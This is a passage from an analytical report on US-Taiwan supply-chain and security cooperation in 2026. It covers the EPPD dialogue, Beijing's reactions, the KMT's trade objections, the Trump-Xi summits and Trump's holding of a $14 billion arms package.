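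The Stimson Center qualifies its view, saying that Washington will have to rebuild Taiwan's trust and that Pax Silica "will not bring about stability by default". It judges that the administration's policies, including the trade war and the war on Iran, have so far been more disruptive than stabilising.

### The dialogue and the National Security Strategy

BowerGroupAsia found that the sixth EPPD round produced few results, but thought it looked more important in light of the US National Security Strategy of December 2025. It says the strategy makes deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority because of Taiwan's dominance in semiconductors and its position near important sea lanes. The sea lanes would still matter to the United States if every chip plant moved to Arizona, so that move alone would not make Taiwan dispensable.

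Under the strategy, the United States plans to field forces that can deny aggression along the first island chain, and presses its allies and partners there to do more. "Denial" means making an attack so unlikely to succeed that the attacker does not try. Denial is mostly military, but an island that can keep its power, communications and factories running is also harder to force into surrender.

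BowerGroupAsia therefore sees the EPPD as a way to help Taiwan withstand disruption and coercion. Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica, which the consultancy considers "part of the design" because Taiwan can work inside a trusted group without the political difficulties of joining formally. The consultancy inferred the link to the strategy by comparing the two agendas, but the work on backup communications and non-Chinese drone parts is consistent with it.

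A blockade is the hardest test of this cooperation. Fang and Khan reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, told a Taipei forum in June that Beijing was practising for possible blockades. Moolenaar also said Xi had ordered the Chinese military to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027, though a deadline for being ready does not mean Xi has decided to attack.

Energy would probably run short before most other things, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. At the same forum, AIT's director, Raymond Greene, offered closer energy cooperation and described the United States as a reliable supplier. American gas would help if a war in the Gulf stopped deliveries from Qatar, but Chinese ships could stop a tanker from Texas as easily as one from Qatar. Storage would be more useful in a blockade because it would let Taiwan's power stations run for longer without deliveries.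 The Global Taiwan Institute reports that, under the January investment memorandum, Taiwan is also expected to build more storage for liquefied gas.

The work on drones and communications could also give Taiwan more time. But much of it was still being planned in December 2026, and it can't replace air defences or outside help in a long blockade.

### Beijing's response

Chinese officials attacked the trade deal and Taiwan's attendance at the first Pax Silica summit, but they appear to have paid little attention to the dialogue itself. The Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office held a press conference on 28 January, the day after the talks. Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, translated answers from the press conference, and none of them mentions the dialogue.

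China's foreign ministry objected to the trade deal over Taiwan's status. It said it opposed any agreement "with sovereign connotations and an official nature" between Taiwan and countries that recognise Beijing (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2026*, 2026). Beijing could make the same objection to the January joint statement, even though AIT and TECRO signed it.

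The Taiwan Affairs Office objected mainly on economic grounds. On 21 January its spokesman, Peng Qing'en, called the deal a "letter of capitulation" to American bullying. In Taiwan Security Monitor's translation, he said that supply-chain cooperation would "drain Taiwan dry" and that moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity would turn it from a "technology island" into a "hollow island".

Peng also said that the $500 billion in the deal amounted to NT$680,000 for every person in Taiwan. This is misleading, because half of the money is credit guarantees and the rest is companies' own investment. Mistreanu reports that this investment includes the $165 billion TSMC had already committed.

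Some of Peng's other figures weaken the warning about a hollow island. Citing press reports, Peng said labour at TSMC's American plants costs more than twice as much as in Taiwan, and the gross profit margin there is one-eighth that of its Taiwanese plants. If so, TSMC has a strong reason to keep most of its production at home.

Peng had similarly attacked Pax Silica in December 2025, saying China opposed the United States "providing a stage" for supporters of Taiwanese independence, Taiwan Security Monitor reported. He also accused Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of undermining the island's competitive industries, according to CGTN's *China criticizes U.S. summit for platform given to Taiwan separatists* (2025). When Washington began its Section 301 investigations in March, the office said the DPP's policy would leave it "squeezed dry and used up completely", according to a Taiwan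 Security Monitor headline.

Beijing's criticism overlaps with real worries in Taiwan, but Beijing has an interest in making those worries worse. If Taiwanese voters conclude that, in Peng's words, "outsiders cannot be relied upon", they may be more willing to accept China's terms. Beijing's statements are therefore poor evidence of whether the cooperation makes Taiwan safer.

### Economic coercion

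China can pressure Taiwan through trade because the two economies are still closely connected. Cross-strait trade was worth $314 billion in 2025, according to Chinese customs figures, more than Taiwan's goods trade with the United States. China can ban a Taiwanese food on health grounds, withhold minerals, stop its tourists from visiting Taiwan or raise tariffs.

China lowered its tariffs on several hundred Taiwanese products under the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement of 2010. It ended the lower rates for 12 petrochemical products on 1 January 2024, less than two weeks before Taiwan's presidential election. In June, a few weeks after Lai took office, it ended them for another 134 products. Beijing said it was responding to Taiwan's restrictions on mainland goods, but the timing suggests that it also wanted to influence or punish Taiwan politically.

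China did not restrict purchases of Taiwanese chips, which its own electronics factories need. This is modest evidence for a narrower version of the silicon shield. China's dependence on these chips seems to affect which Taiwanese industries Beijing is willing to hurt, though it might not prevent a war.

The fall in Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan is a less certain case because China may have been aiming its mineral controls at the United States.

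At the EPPD, the two sides have responded to coercion mainly by looking for other suppliers of minerals and drone parts, which would make a Chinese export ban less effective. That does not help a company that loses its customers in China. Neither side has announced a joint fund to compensate such companies or a plan for the United States to buy their goods. A Taiwanese manufacturer that turns to the American market instead may have to pay the new US tariffs.

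### The opposition's objections

The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) objects to the ART mainly over food safety and American competition, and some of the terms support its concern. The Global Taiwan Institute reports that Taiwan would accept cars that meet American safety standards, align its rules on imported beef and pork with international standards, and halve its tariff on some pork products over three years. But Taiwan would keep its tariffs on 27 products, including rice, chicken, oysters and garlic, which would protect some of its farmers. Following international food standards would not by itself make food unsafe, though it could stop Taiwan from applying stricter rules that its voters prefer.

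Lai's government said that the tariff talks had achieved their goals and that its "Taiwan model" had won American support, according to a question at the Taiwan Affairs Office's January press conference. Under this model, Taiwanese companies expand in the United States with government credit while keeping their base at home. The government has also responded to fears of losing the chip industry by saying that shifting 40 per cent of capacity is impossible.

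The parties disagree more deeply about how to deal with Beijing. KMT chair Cheng Li-wen has said that most Taiwanese want more exchanges with the mainland and that her party should help "break the ice", according to another question put to the office. The KMT was also preparing a think-tank forum with the Chinese Communist Party. If talks lowered the risk of war, they could improve Taiwan's security more than a new satellite contract would.

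Beijing's conditions are the main difficulty. It will hold official talks only with a Taiwanese government that accepts the "1992 Consensus", its name for an understanding that both sides belong to one China. Lai rejects it. He has said he wants dialogue with China "under the principle of equal dignity", and that Taiwan's resolve to protect its sovereignty will not change. A KMT government could probably restart talks, but Beijing would still want them to end in unification.

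Taiwan could talk to Beijing and cooperate with Washington at the same time, and the opposition majority approved money for American weapons in May. But the ART would make it harder to do both, because the United States could end the agreement if Taiwan signed a new trade deal with China. A future KMT president who signed such a deal would risk higher American tariffs.

### What Trump and Xi said about Taiwan

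Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and Xi raised Taiwan each time.

| Meeting | Xi's message on Taiwan | Trump's response |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14 and 15 May | Mishandling the issue could lead to "clashes and even conflicts" | Said US policy had not changed; put an arms package on hold |
| Washington, 24 and 25 September | The United States should oppose Taiwanese independence | Made no immediate public comment |
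| Shenzhen, 19 November | The United States should "do the right thing" and avoid disrupting relations | Said the United States does not support independence |

When Fox News asked Trump after the May meeting whether Taiwan's people should feel more or less secure, he answered "Neutral" (Colombo, 2026, *Trump warns Taiwan not to expect blank check from US military*). He said he did not want anyone to "go independent" and then expect Americans to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". He also said Taiwan had "somebody there now that wants to go independent", probably meaning Lai.

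American presidents have usually left it unclear whether they would fight for Taiwan, which helps to deter China only if its leaders think the US might. Trump's complaint about the distance probably made American intervention seem less likely, and that is hard to offset with a joint statement on supply chains.

In response, Taiwan's presidential office stressed that US policy was unchanged and said that the Republic of China was already a sovereign and independent country. On that view, Lai does not need to declare independence, but Beijing treats the claim itself as separatism.

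In September Xi asked the United States to say that it "opposed" Taiwanese independence. The Biden administration had said that it did "not support" independence, which leaves the question to China and Taiwan. Opposing independence would rule out one of the possible outcomes. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official quoted by Gan and Jiang, said China would use the new wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

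Trump does not seem to have agreed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he said at Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" independence. As Chinese state media, Xinhua would have had good reason to report the stronger word if he had used it.

Taiwan may have benefited from receiving less attention as the year went on. Trump and Xi did not discuss it in detail at their September summit, according to *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). Wang Hung-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said that many of the bad outcomes people had expected from the summit "didn't happen" (*Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit*, AsiaOne, 2026).

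### "Vital partner" and the arms package

American officials appear to have rarely used the exact phrase "vital partner" after January, but they continued to praise Taiwan in similar terms. In June, Greene spoke of its "key role" in semiconductors and advanced manufacturing and repeated that the United States opposes unilateral changes to the status quo. Washington risks little by praising Taiwan, so arms sales are a better test of how much it will risk for the island.

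The Trump administration began well by this measure. In December 2025 it approved $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, the largest package at the time. China responded with live-fire drills around the island. Congress approved a second package, worth $14 billion, in January 2026, the month of the dialogue. It includes interceptors for the Patriot and NASAMS air defence systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*.

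Trump has not approved the second package. In May he said he was holding it "in abeyance", that the decision "depends on China" and that the weapons were "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted in return, but he had been pushing Beijing to buy more American goods and help pressure Iran. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Mistreanu this was close to a "nightmare scenario" for Taiwan, in which the great powers bargain over the island without it.

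Later signals about the arms package were mixed. In June Trump said "We're looking at that" when asked about the package, and said he would "always talk" to Lai, according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, expected Trump to move the package forward soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). But in September Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel the Washington summit if Trump approved the package.

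David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, denied that the administration was sacrificing Taiwan to please Xi and called Trump "as strong on Taiwan as I've ever seen anybody". Perdue said that Trump had defended arms sales to Taiwan by telling Xi that the United States sells arms to many countries, and had asked whether Xi wanted to buy some, according to Associated Press' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026).

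Taiwan's government has avoided criticising Trump. Its defence minister said in late September that American arms sales were unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). This is legally true because the Taiwan Relations Act still provides for such sales, but the Act sets no deadline for any particular package.

Deputy foreign minister Francois Wu made the silicon shield argument, saying it was in America's interest to keep selling arms to Taiwan and to let Taiwan's semiconductor industry "continue contributing to the world". So far, Trump has not released the weapons.

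Trump had still not approved the package on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Chen Ming-chi, the deputy foreign minister who had attended the January dialogue, said that day that the United States understood Taiwan's defence needs. Trump and Xi were expected to meet at the G20 summit before the end of the year. Trump can use the package as leverage only while he leaves it undecided, which gives him a reason to delay.
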